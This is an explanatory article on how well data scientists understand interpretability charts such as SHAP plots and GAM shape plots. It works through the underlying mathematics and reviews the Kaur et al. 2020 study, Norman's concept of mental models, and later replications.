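# Whether People Understand Interpretability Tools: Reading Explanation Charts and the Mental Models Behind the Readings

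## What do explanation charts show, and what counts as understanding one?

Interpretability tools, sometimes called explainability tools, are software for explaining how a machine-learning model works or why it gave a particular output. A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past cases how to turn a set of inputs, called features, into a prediction, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month. Many accurate models consist of hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can follow a prediction through them by hand. An interpretability tool provides a shorter account instead, usually by scoring each feature and showing the scores in a chart.

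The main users of explanation charts are practitioners, who build or evaluate models as part of their work. They use the charts to find errors in their data and to decide whether a model is ready for use. Both tasks depend on reading the charts' bars and curves correctly, which is harder than it looks. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 197 data scientists and found that few could accurately describe the axes of such charts.

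### The model, the method and the chart

In a standard machine learning exercise based on 1994 US census records, a model uses a person's age, education, occupation, weekly hours and other details to predict whether they earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The makers of two widely used interpretability tools demonstrate them on this dataset, and Kaur and colleagues built their survey around it.

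Suppose a chart for such a model has a sharp jump at age 40. The model may have learned the jump from the data. The jump may instead come from the method, the calculation that turned the model's behaviour into one number per feature, since many methods only approximate that behaviour. Or it may come from the chart, because a stretched axis can make a small bump look like a sharp jump. Readers easily confuse these three sources because they see only the chart. But the sources are distinct, since several methods can be applied to one model, and the numbers from one method can be plotted in several charts.

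In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat any explanation of a prediction as a second, simpler model, which they call the "explanation model" and define as an interpretable approximation of the original. Such an approximation can misdescribe a model that predicts well, or faithfully describe a model that is wrong about the world.

### Generalized additive models

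For one family of models that gap nearly closes. A generalized additive model, or GAM, has a form simple enough for charts to show the model itself. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, write it as

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

The left side contains the expected outcome, $E[y]$, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of yes. On the right, $\beta_0$ is a fixed starting value, and each $f_j$ is a function of a single feature $x_j$. These functions can take any shape. The one for age, for example, might rise steeply from 20 to 50 and then level off. The link function $g$ is needed because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while the sum on the right can be any number. For yes-or-no outcomes, $g$ is usually the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of yes. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of one half, log-odds of 1 mean about 0.73,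 and log-odds of −1 mean about 0.27.

To get a prediction from a GAM, one looks up each of the person's features on its own curve, such as age on the age curve and hours on the hours curve, adds the results to $\beta_0$, and converts the total into a probability. Nori and colleagues describe each function as a lookup table for this reason. Their software package, InterpretML, includes a modern GAM named the Explainable Boosting Machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still treats as a leading example of a readable model. It learns its curves through many small corrections, cycling through the features one at a time so that their order does not matter. It can also add terms for pairs of features that matter jointly.

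The Explainable Boosting Machine loses little accuracy by being readable. On the census data, it scored 0.928 on a measure of how well a model ranks high earners above everyone else, where 1 is perfect. LightGBM, a large collection of decision trees that nobody can read directly, scored the same. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a single fixed weight, scored 0.907.

### SHAP values

Most models are not sums of separate curves, so practitioners need an external method to explain them. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each feature a share of a single prediction. It divides the shares using a rule from cooperative game theory, which Lloyd Shapley devised to split a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributes.

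The rule requires an odd ingredient: the output a model would give if it had only some of the features. Most models cannot run with blanks, so the method takes averages. For "age only" it keeps this person's age, fills in the other features from many other people in the data, and takes the mean of the resulting outputs. (Strictly, Lundberg and Lee define the quantity as the expected output given the features one has; filling in from the data at large is a shortcut that assumes the features are independent of each other.) Write $v(S)$ for this average output when the model has the features in the set $S$, and $F$ for the set of all features. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

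$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to the features already in $S$. That change can depend on which features were added before, so the formula averages it over every possible order. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ precede $i$.

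With two features the sum is short enough to do by hand. Take a model that predicts high income from age and weekly hours, and one particular person. In log-odds, the output is −1.0 with neither feature known, −0.2 with age only, −0.6 with hours only, and 1.0 with both. Only two orders exist:

| Order of arrival | Age adds | Hours adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then hours | −0.2 − (−1.0) = 0.8 | 1.0 − (−0.2) = 1.2 |
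| Hours, then age | 1.0 − (−0.6) = 1.6 | −0.6 − (−1.0) = 0.4 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Age gets 1.2 and hours 0.8. Together they account for the whole rise of 2.0 from the baseline of −1.0 to the output of 1.0, which takes the probability from about 0.27 to about 0.73. Age alone adds 0.8 and hours alone adds 0.4. The remaining 0.8 appears only when the model has both features, and the rule splits it evenly between them. In a GAM without paired terms, and with independent features, nothing would remain to split, so age would add the same amount whether it was added before or after hours.

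Lundberg and Lee prove that among methods that give additive scores of this kind, only Shapley's rule meets three conditions at once. The baseline and the scores must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must score zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score must not fall. The theorem is a good argument for dividing a prediction this way, if the reader wants it divided. Exact scores are hard to compute because the number of sets of features doubles with each extra feature. The 14 features of the census data already give 16,384 sets, so software relies on estimates or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

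The figure of 1.2 is a rise in log-odds, but it can be mistaken for a probability, a fixed rise in probability, or the prediction itself. It cannot be a probability because no probability exceeds 1. The rise in probability it produces depends on the starting point. From log-odds of −1.0, the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.55, but from 3.0 it rises only from 0.95 to 0.99. The prediction is a separate number, 1.0 in log-odds.

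The SHAP value of 1.2 for age measures this person against the average. Probably the most tempting mistake is to read it as the effect of one more year of age. A linear model, in which every year counts the same, shows why this is wrong. For such a model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value equals its weight multiplied by the difference between this person's value and the average value. If each year adds 0.05 to the log-odds, and the person is 50 in a population with an average age of 38, then age gets a SHAP value of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, whereas one more year would add 0.05.

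### What the axes mean

Several kinds of chart can show the same contributions, whether those come from a GAM or from SHAP. The table lists the charts' axes for a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, with contributions in log-odds.

| Chart | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | What one mark stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global importance chart | Average size of a feature's contribution, ignoring its sign | Features, largest first | One feature across many people |
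| GAM component plot | Value of one feature, such as age | Contribution of that feature, with the title "Score" | The contribution at that age, the same for everyone |
| SHAP dependence plot | Value of one feature | SHAP value of that feature, with the title "Shap value" | One person |
| Waterfall plot | Model output | Features, with this person's values | One feature's contribution for one person |
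| Force plot | Model output | None | One feature's contribution for one person |

Global importance charts summarise a model's behaviour over many cases by averaging the size of each feature's contribution, ignoring its sign. A feature that adds 1 for half the people and subtracts 1 for the other half therefore gets a bar of length 1, not 0. A long bar indicates that the feature moves predictions a good deal, but not in which direction.

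GAM component plots and SHAP dependence plots look alike, and in both the height is a feature's contribution to the prediction, not the predicted income. If the age curve is below zero at 25, being 25 lowers the model's output relative to a reference point, though a 25-year-old whose other features are favourable may still get a high prediction. The reference point in a GAM is partly a convention. Adding a constant to the age curve and subtracting it from $\beta_0$ changes no predictions, so software fixes the zero, typically at the average over the training data. Unlike a GAM component, which has one height at age 45, a SHAP dependence plot may show dots at several heights there, because age's contribution in a more complicated model can depend on a person's other features.

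Waterfall and force plots are local explanations, which means they describe a single prediction. According to the documentation page for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the plot is read from the bottom. The lowest bar starts at the expected output over a background dataset, and each row moves the total right (red) or left (blue) until the top row ends at the model's output for this person. The SHAP reference manual adds that the rows are ordered by the size of their contributions, with the smallest grouped at the bottom if there are too many to show. A force plot lays the same contributions end to end along one line, with the upward and downward ones meeting at the output.

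For the person in the worked example, the lower bar of the waterfall would be hours, running from −1.0 to −0.2, and the upper bar would be age, running from −0.2 to 1.0. The model's output with hours alone was −0.6, though a careful reader might take it to be −0.2, where the hours bar ends. Each bar shows a feature's average effect over both orders of adding the features, so only the two ends of the waterfall are model outputs, and the positions between them result from how the chart stacks the bars. A position left of zero on this axis means a probability below one half, whereas a bar pointing left means only that the feature lowered the output, whatever its starting point.

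### ICE curves and counterfactual explanations

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots a model's predictions for one person against the values of a feature, which neither kind of contribution chart does. To draw one, the software takes one case, varies one feature across its range while holding the rest fixed, and plots the model's prediction at each step. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced ICE curves as a refinement of an older chart, the partial dependence plot, which is the average of these curves over all the cases.

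The average curve can hide large differences between cases. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one feature raised the outcome steeply when a second feature was zero or above, and lowered it just as steeply otherwise. The partial dependence plot of a model trained on these cases was nearly flat, as if the feature did not matter, but the ICE curves split into a rising set and a falling set. The pattern was milder in a model of real house prices in Boston, where the average curve for the age of homes was largely flat but predicted prices rose with age in some neighbourhoods. If a model is additive, a feature's ICE curves all have the same shape and differ only in height, so plotting them also helps check whether the shape of the average curve holds for every case.

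Counterfactual explanations describe which inputs would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes the inputs as little as possible. Which change is smallest depends on how one measures the distance between two cases, and people cannot change some features, such as age, so Wachter and colleagues often prefer to offer several counterfactuals. They designed the approach for people affected by automated decisions, who may want to contest a refusal or get a better result next time.

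Such a statement describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that their approach does not rely on knowledge of causes in the world, so the example does not imply that a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay. The statement also contains information that SHAP values lack. Scores of 1.2 for age and 0.8 for hours do not show how much younger the person would have to be for the model to predict a low income.

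### Mental models and conceptual models

A tool's designers know all this, but its users have to work it out from what is in front of them. The standard terms for this situation come from the study of household objects. Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* defines a conceptual model as "an explanation, usually highly simplified, of how something works". The version in a user's head is a mental model. It can be incomplete or even inaccurate and still be useful, but only while the assumptions behind it hold.

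Norman's best-known case is his own refrigerator, which had a freezer compartment, a fresh-food compartment and two controls. One control adjusted the only thermostat, and the other divided the cold air from the only cooling unit between the compartments, so each control affected both. But the controls were labeled "freezer" and "refrigerator", which would lead anyone to infer that each set the temperature of its own compartment. With that mental model, setting the temperatures was almost impossible, and the 24 hours that each adjustment took to settle made it even harder.

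Norman calls everything a user can go on, from the look of the object to its manual, the system image. His essay *Design as Communication* argues that designers reach users only through the product, so they must rely on the system image alone to bring the user's model into line with their own. For a SHAP chart, the system image consists of the picture, an axis title and whatever documentation the reader opens. The axis title "Shap value" contains no reference to a baseline or an average over orders. Readers have to supply these themselves, and may instead supply something from their experience with ordinary charts, where taller usually means more of the thing being measured. Unlike the refrigerator, which eventually got too cold, a misread chart may give no sign that anything is wrong.

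Kaur and colleagues apply Norman's terms slightly more narrowly to interpretability tools: the mental model is a person's perception of the tool, and the conceptual model is the use its designer intended. A practitioner also has a mental model of the machine-learning model itself, and either mental model can be accurate without the other. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, count a mental model of a machine-learning model as accurate when it "functionally mirrors" the model's overall behaviour. Because mental models can't be observed directly, they propose indirect tests, such as asking people to predict the model's output for new inputs and comparing those who saw explanations with those who did not. Someone who knows exactly how SHAP divides a prediction could still do badly on that test.

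### Three levels of understanding

"Understanding a chart" can mean several things, some harder than others, and a study that tests for the easiest may find that many people understand. At the lowest level, a person reads off a value, for example that age has a score of 1.2, that marital status has the longest bar, or that the curve peaks at 50. This requires only some familiarity with charts. One multiple-choice question in the survey by Kaur and colleagues tested this level by asking which feature was the third most important according to the tool. A person can answer it correctly without knowing what "importance" means in that tool.

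At the next level, a person can say what the value means. A full explanation of the score of 1.2 would be roughly that this person's age raised the model's output by 1.2 in log-odds, relative to the average output over the background data and averaged over the orders in which the features could be added. Practitioners don't need to use this wording or derive the formula, but they do need to know the unit, the baseline, and that the number describes the model's output for one person. To test this level, Kaur and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words what each axis represented, and did not count repeating the axis title as an accurate answer.

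The highest level of understanding is knowing what one cannot infer from the value, and a reader can define the value correctly without knowing this. In an example waterfall plot in SHAP's documentation, a capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply lowers a person's predicted chance of earning over 50,000 dollars. A reader might find this strange and ask what the model would predict with a larger gain, or with none. The documentation warns that the plot cannot show this, because it holds data for a single person at a single value. A scatter plot over many people suggests that in this model a small capital gain lowers the predicted chance of a high income more than no gain does. An ICE curve would show how the prediction changes for this particular person. Neither chart explains why the model learned this pattern, and the documentation says that finding out would require a deeper look at the data.

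Common sense can make this kind of error harder to notice. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model classes a 37-year-old first-class passenger as a survivor, and a practitioner uses SHAP charts to consider which change would reverse that prediction. Cutting the fare from 52.55 to 10 dollars reverses it. Raising the age to 70 sounds right too, since older passengers were less likely to survive, but it leaves the prediction unchanged because travelling first class offsets the greater age. A practitioner who chose age could still have read every bar and defined a SHAP value correctly.

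## Could data scientists say what the charts in front of them showed?

Few data scientists could say what the charts showed in the one study that tested this directly. In a 2020 survey, Kaur and colleagues showed data scientists three types of explanation chart and asked them to describe the axes. Depending on the chart, between 1.9% and 5.6% described the score axis accurately, and about half did not understand it at all.

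The survey was the last of three stages. Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about their daily work, and identified six common problems in building and evaluating models. They then built these problems into a dataset and a list of questions, and watched eleven data scientists work through them with an interpretability tool, in what they call a contextual inquiry. The survey gave the same data, models and tools to 197 more data scientists.

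### Two tools and an altered dataset

Each participant used either InterpretML's GAM, whose charts show the model itself, or the SHAP software package, which explained a LightGBM model. The tool was chosen at random. Kaur and colleagues wanted to use the same model with both tools, but computing SHAP explanations for the GAM was not feasible. LightGBM was a close substitute because both models consist of many small decision trees. The two were almost equally accurate on test cases (0.907 for the GAM and 0.904 for LightGBM). All participants received a tutorial, based on the tools' documentation, with a light overview of the mathematics and a guide to the charts, including their axes.

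The researchers took the data from the 1994 census records and deliberately introduced some flaws. The table lists the six problems, how each entered the task, and how many of the eleven people in the contextual inquiry noticed it.

| Problem | How it entered the task | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Data that change over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work on current data, adjusted for inflation | 10 |
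| Duplicate categories | Three names for one employer: "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker", "Federal Govt." | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice, under two names | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
| Debugging from few cases | A request to improve the model using local explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

The age problem imitates the common shortcut of replacing missing values with the average. Kaur and colleagues changed the age of a tenth of the people who earned more than 50,000 dollars to 38, the average in the data, but changed none of the others. Suppose a sample has 25 people aged 38, and 8 of them, about a third, are high earners. Changing the age of 24 other high earners to 38 makes it 32 out of 49, or about two thirds. A model trained on the altered sample will learn that people of exactly 38 tend to have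 high incomes, and its age chart will have a spike there. The chart describes the model correctly and the model describes its data correctly, so data scientists can catch the error only by noticing that the spike is odd and going back to the data.

The redundant education features affect a chart in a less obvious way. If two features contain the same information, a model can use either, so the importance that would have made one long bar may split into two shorter ones. A reader who ranks features by bar length will then underrate education.

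### What eleven data scientists noticed

Participants in the contextual inquiry worked in a notebook, an interactive document that combines code, data and charts, and could explore freely before answering ten questions. Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, though the counts in the table give 2.6. The scoring was generous because any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any wish for further tests, counted as noticing.

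Even this average overstates how well the participants read the charts. Of the 29 successes in the table, 18 came from the two problems that required little or no chart reading. Participants could doubt that a model from 1994 still works, or see that 20 cases are too few to debug from, without a chart. The other four problems were flaws in the data that the charts could reveal. On those, the eleven participants had 11 successes out of a possible 44, an average of one each.

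The data scientists rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Their average confidence fell below 5 on only one question, which asked them to improve the model from 20 wrong predictions, an obviously difficult task. They had no comparably clear sign of a problem with the spike at 38.

The eleven participants were all from one company, had spent an average of two years in their current role, and were only moderately familiar with the tool they used. Four of them noticed the age spike, and fewer might have found the flaw by looking at the data alone. Testing that requires a comparison group without charts, which this study lacked and Kaur and colleagues added in their 2024 experiment.

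### The survey and its four groups

Kaur and colleagues recruited survey participants through company mailing lists and social media, and accepted people who rated their own machine-learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. They received 253 responses and discarded 56 that contained gibberish or the same text in every open field.

The remaining 197 fell into four groups. Of those who used the GAM, 49 saw the normal charts and 51 saw charts with swapped feature names. Of those who used SHAP, 51 saw the normal charts and 46 saw the swapped ones. In both the global and local charts, the swap put the names of the least important features on the longest bars and the names of the most important on the shortest. If a model relied heavily on marital status and hardly at all on native country, for example, the swapped chart would show native country as the main influence on income. The swap tested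 whether people respond to what an explanation contains or merely to the presence of a chart.

Participants answered four blocks of questions, one each on global importance, the relationship between age and income, a correct prediction and a wrong prediction. Each block had a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was in the chart, an open question and several confidence ratings. Participants then described the axes of every chart they had seen and rated how ready the model was for deployment.

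### The axis descriptions

In all three types of chart, one axis showed a score and had a short title such as "Shap value". Kaur and colleagues counted a description of this axis as accurate if it explained what the values represented, as partially accurate if it was correct but incomplete, and as superficial if it only repeated the title. Three of the researchers revised the coding until they agreed on every answer.

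| Type of chart | Accurate | Partially accurate | Superficial | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local explanation | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| GAM component or SHAP dependence plot | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Global importance | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

It is unclear how many people these percentages are based on. Three people out of 197 would be 1.5% and four would be 2.0%, so at least the 1.9% must have a different base, which the paper does not give.

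The global chart looks the simplest of the three but had the fewest accurate or partially accurate answers. A full answer only had to say that each bar shows the average size of a feature's contributions. Perhaps the word "importance" seems to need no explanation. A longer bar means a more important feature, so a reader can rank the features without asking what the length measures.

People who misread the axis often mistook the score for the person's actual outcome or the model's prediction. A reader who does this will think an age curve below zero at 25 means the model predicts a low income for every 25-year-old.

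The low figures may partly reflect strict coding. Counting the partially accurate answers as well raises the share to 22.0% for local charts, 9.4% for component and dependence plots, and 3.8% for global charts. The superficial answers are harder to interpret. Someone who typed "Shap value" may have known exactly what one is but not felt like explaining it at the end of a survey that took 44 minutes on average. If everyone who repeated the axis title understood it, about half of the participants understood each axis. For the global chart, the share who knew roughly what the axis meant could be anywhere from 4%, if none of those people understood the title, to 52%, if all of them did. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to separate a general grasp of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores.

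The wrong answers are firmer evidence, since calling the score a prediction shows a misunderstanding and not just a reluctance to type. But SHAP's local chart was a force plot, whose axis does show the model's output, so "the model's prediction" is close to a correct description of it. The paper lists that answer among the typical wrong ones without distinguishing between charts, so some of the 54.6% may deserve more credit. This objection does not apply to the other two types of chart, where nearly half of the answers were also wrong.

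A person may also use a chart competently without being able to describe its axis. The contextual inquiry partly addresses this, because it tested use and most participants missed most of the flaws in the data. It is also evidence against blaming the survey's format for the confusion. Its eleven participants were also confused about what the values stood for, even though they could explore the data themselves, while survey participants saw only static charts and the results of common commands.

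### GAM charts were easier to read than SHAP charts

Before analysing the survey, Kaur and colleagues registered eight outcomes and the comparisons they would make. The axis descriptions were not among them. In the table, "none" means no statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | GAM compared with SHAP | Swapped names compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to four multiple-choice questions | Higher with GAM | None |
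| Confidence in understanding the charts | Higher with GAM | None |
| Mental workload | Lower with GAM | None |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | None | None |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower with GAM, among those who saw swapped names | Lower with swapped names |
| Rating of readiness for deployment | None | None |
| Suspicion of the data or model | None | None |
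| Suspicion of the tool | None | None |

Kaur and colleagues ran forty tests, five comparisons for each of eight outcomes, and did not correct for multiple testing. At the usual 5% threshold, about two in forty tests would come out significant by chance even if there were no real differences. The GAM's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared in three related outcomes, with both normal and swapped names.

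The cause of the advantage is less certain. The two groups saw different models, methods and charts, so the result compares two software packages and does not show that GAMs themselves are easier to understand. Chart scaling may explain part of the advantage. Eight SHAP users in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found the charts very confusing and reported that inconsistent scales had misled them. The software drew long bars even when every feature contributed little. Many participants in the 2020 contextual inquiry also misjudged contributions because they did not notice that the axis ranges differed between charts.

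GAM charts can be hard to read too. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) tested 144 plots with 57 participants and found that the number of local peaks and dips in a curve predicted how much mental effort people reported. In the 2020 survey, GAM users' advantage was in reading values off the charts. The published axis percentages combine results for both tools, so they don't show whether GAM users were better at explaining what a score meant.

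People who saw the swapped names were less confident in the model, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. They seem to have trusted the chart and blamed the model. That was a fair inference, since they couldn't tell a scrambled chart of a sensible model from a correct chart of a strange one. GAM users were the more sceptical of the model when the names were swapped, which Kaur and colleagues count in favour of GAMs.

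But few participants wrote down any suspicion, and the swap made no detectable difference to their ratings of whether the model was ready for deployment. Comparing two groups of about 50 people each can reliably detect only medium or larger effects, so the study could have missed a small effect on the ratings.

### Experience, reading accuracy and willingness to deploy

About two thirds of the survey participants rated the model as more ready for deployment than not, while 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave low ratings. The low ratings were the better judgement, because the model had learned errors planted in its training data, which were about 25 years old. Kaur and colleagues looked for factors associated with low ratings, in analyses they describe as exploratory and had not registered in advance.

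Two things significantly predicted correct multiple-choice answers about the charts: how large a part machine learning played in a participant's daily work, and how long the participant had been using it. Time in the current job and familiarity with the census data, interpretability or the tool did not. Together, all these factors accounted for about 27% of the variation in accuracy. The link with experience may not hold everywhere. In a study reported in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people, from novices to experts, read charts from a GAM with paired terms. Their accuracy did not rise with their self-rated expertise, though a modest relationship could easily go undetected in so small a group.

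Respondents to the 2020 survey who read the charts more accurately also tended to be more confident that they understood them, with a correlation of 0.49 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). This is somewhat reassuring, but the questions tested only the easiest kind of understanding, reading a value off a chart.

Participants with more machine-learning experience and those who read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy the model, while those who found the explanations and the model reasonable were more willing. The effect of accuracy was modest. Its coefficient was −0.01, apparently per percentage point, so a participant with all four answers right would rate their willingness to deploy about one point lower on the seven-point scale than an otherwise similar participant with none right.

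Kaur and colleagues interpret this as a tension between cognitive factors, such as experience, and social factors, which they say include confidence in the explanations. The correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations is weak, at −0.17, though they call it strong. Experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in that confidence. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model is −0.27, or about 7% of the variation. A survey like this also cannot show whether reading a chart accurately makes people more cautious or whether cautious people read charts more carefully.

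*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found the same pattern. It compared six kinds of explanation chart for biased models, including SHAP waterfall and force plots, and found that better comprehension was associated with lower trust.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the axis-description task with practitioners, so the percentages rest on a single survey with one dataset and versions of the tools from around 2020. Later studies have usually measured something else or tested other people. The 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues included 119 practitioners, but it tested their conclusions about the data and the model. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) had ten novices and ten experts interpret several kinds of explanation, including SHAP, to assess usability and satisfaction. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) measured comprehension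 of local importance charts and ICE curves, but only 11 of its 316 participants claimed extensive knowledge of AI.

The closest thing to a replication repeats only the contextual inquiry, not the survey. For *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch bank ING, Baghele (2021) gave ten data scientists the same two tools. Baghele replaced the census records with data on home-equity credit, because the census data are so well known that participants might have spotted the alterations from memory. This time the planted spike was in the average age of an applicant's credit accounts, which Baghele set to its mean of 78 months for 10% of the good risks.

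Nine of the ten participants noticed the spike, compared with four of eleven in the original study. They did no better on the other flaws. Two noticed the redundant features, one the duplicate categories and one the arbitrary categories, and participants again found about two problems each on average. The method may partly explain why more people noticed the spike, since Baghele's participants thought aloud and a passing remark counted. Some who mentioned the spike did not pursue it. The choice of feature may also matter. Baghele suspects that people bring their own ideas about familiar features such as age, and so are more likely to misuse or neglect what a chart shows about them. It is easy to think of a reason why people approaching 40 earn more, but hard to think of one why 78 months of credit history would make a difference.

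Baghele has only indirect evidence on whether data scientists understood the axes. All four data scientists in preliminary interviews found the tools' output difficult, including its scales and axis values. Baghele then asked the ten main participants whether they understood the axes of the global chart, and recorded difficulty in three. Asking people whether they understand a chart is a much weaker test than asking them to explain it, as the confidence rating of 5.6 out of 7 in the original contextual inquiry suggests. Baghele's participants were slightly less confident, at 4.9, and much less willing to deploy the model, at 2.85 out of 7, partly because they thought it was not accurate enough.

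The most recent study of practitioners raises a doubt about how the 2020 survey recruited its participants. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, first advertised on public forums and LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, most of these people knew far less than expected from their scores, and they were using generative AI during the study. Naqvi and colleagues discarded this round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and personal networks. They also dropped a self-rating scale because almost everybody rated themselves highly. The 2020 survey relied on self-ratings and recruited partly through social media, offering a 20-dollar gift card. Chatbots could not have answered it in 2020, but some participants may have been less qualified than they claimed, which would lower the share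 of accurate descriptions.

The same confusion appeared among the people Naqvi and colleagues did vet, so poor recruits cannot be the whole explanation. Their final group had 12 experts and 11 novices, all with some training in data science, who explored data on Titanic passengers using SHAP charts and a tutorial. On ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. A gap this small between groups of this size may be due to chance. Participants could also answer using their own code instead of the charts, so the scores do not measure chart reading alone.

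Several of the experts still could not work out how the software calculates SHAP values, even though they had read the tutorial and answered most of the questions correctly. One wondered whether a value of −0.86 was a slope, which is the same mistake as reading the SHAP value for age as the effect of one more year.

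## What did practitioners believe the tools were for?

Practitioners who cannot say what a score means still have to decide what to do with it, and their decision depends on what they think the tool is for. Kaur and colleagues gathered these beliefs from remarks in the contextual inquiry and written answers in the survey, then compared them with the designers' conceptual model. They knew that model firsthand for one tool, because Harsha Nori and Samuel Jenkins, who introduced InterpretML, co-wrote the study.

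The tools are meant for investigation. A data scientist uses a chart of what a model has learned to look for patterns that seem wrong, then goes back to the data to find out where they came from. Most participants didn't use the tools this way. Kaur and colleagues describe the departures with two terms from research on automation, misuse (relying on a tool too much) and disuse (relying on it too little).

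### The chart as proof, and as confirmation

Some participants took a clear chart as evidence that the model was sound. A survey respondent with four years of machine-learning experience did not "see any red flags as confirmed by the explanations", though the feature names on the charts had been swapped. In the contextual inquiry, a GAM user found the charts very transparent and trusted the tool more as a result. This user did not know why age 38 had the strongest positive effect on income, but decided that it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it.

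The designers meant the chart to be a starting point for checking the model, but these readers treated it as the result of that check. A chart can be clear and faithful even when the model is bad, so only what the chart shows about the model can count for or against it.

Other participants used the tool to confirm what they already thought. A SHAP user ran several tests on the data, concluded "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!", and gave confidence ratings of 7 out of 7. The test and the model both used the altered data, so they would agree whether or not the ages were right. Checking a second source is normally good practice, and this comparison could have exposed a fault in SHAP's calculation, but it could not have exposed the error the researchers had planted.

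Survey respondents did much the same with stories instead of statistics. One approved of the model for giving widowed people a higher chance of a high income, because they are more likely to inherit assets, although an inheritance is not a salary. Another explained a local chart by saying that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and being white all point to a high income, but the names on that chart had been swapped. The story was plausible because of what the respondent knew about American incomes, and it would have been just as plausible next to almost any arrangement of the bars.

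### Trusting a popular tool, and giving up on one

Several people in the contextual inquiry trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available and widely used. One SHAP user admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but said, "I figure they were showing SHAP values for a reason." This person continued after guessing that log-odds might make relationships easier to judge.

A package's popularity is some evidence that it calculates what its documentation describes, since thousands of users have had the chance to find bugs. It is no evidence that a given reader has understood the output, let alone that the model is good. Lundberg and Lee's theorem, the best formal argument for SHAP, covers only how to divide a prediction among the features.

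Two participants, by contrast, gave up on the tools. One, a SHAP user, had been among the most careful readers in the study. This participant noticed that the axis ranges differed between charts, which many others missed, and asked whether one needed calipers to measure a feature's weight on a force plot. After realising that they did not understand how SHAP calculated its scores, they wanted to recheck all their answers and finally wondered, "is this an 'interpretability tool'?" The other, a GAM user, objected that the software drew pictures without interpreting them.

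Kaur and colleagues class both cases as disuse. Both practitioners expected the software to supply the interpretation, which its designers had left to the reader. They gave up on charts that contained clues to several of the planted flaws. Still, refusing to rely on a number they couldn't explain seems wiser than the SHAP user's decision to carry on. A study that measured only how much people used a tool would rank the SHAP user's decision above theirs.

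### Abilities that no tool had

Kaur and colleagues also asked survey respondents how they would use the charts in their own work. Some respondents named things the tools can do, such as finding a model's most important features. Others named things that no interpretability tool could do, such as automatically checking a dataset for social bias or a model for unfair outcomes.

One respondent came close to using a chart as a bias check, writing after looking at the top features that the model did not seem "very much impacted by ethnicity or gender bias". But a short bar for gender means only that predictions move little with the gender feature itself. The census data also include family relationship, with categories such as "husband" and "wife", and a model that uses these can treat men and women differently while its bar for gender stays near zero. Detecting this requires comparing the model's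 predictions and errors for men and women, which none of the charts in the study did.

This belief is probably the most dangerous of the five, because someone who thinks the software has already checked for bias has no reason to look at its charts, while someone who trusts a popular package too much may still look and see something odd.

### Reasons for deploying the model

Most people who rated the model as ready to deploy relied on intuition from their past work and did not consider the explanations carefully, according to Kaur and colleagues. Beliefs about the tools were not the main reason people gave for wanting to deploy it. One SHAP user wrote that the performance figures seemed good and that, based on experience with such figures, they would deploy the model and see if it worked. It is unclear which figures this person meant, since a GAM user in the same survey refused to deploy the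 model partly because there was no overall test score. Some of those who relied on intuition said they would convince a customer simply by asking the customer to trust them.

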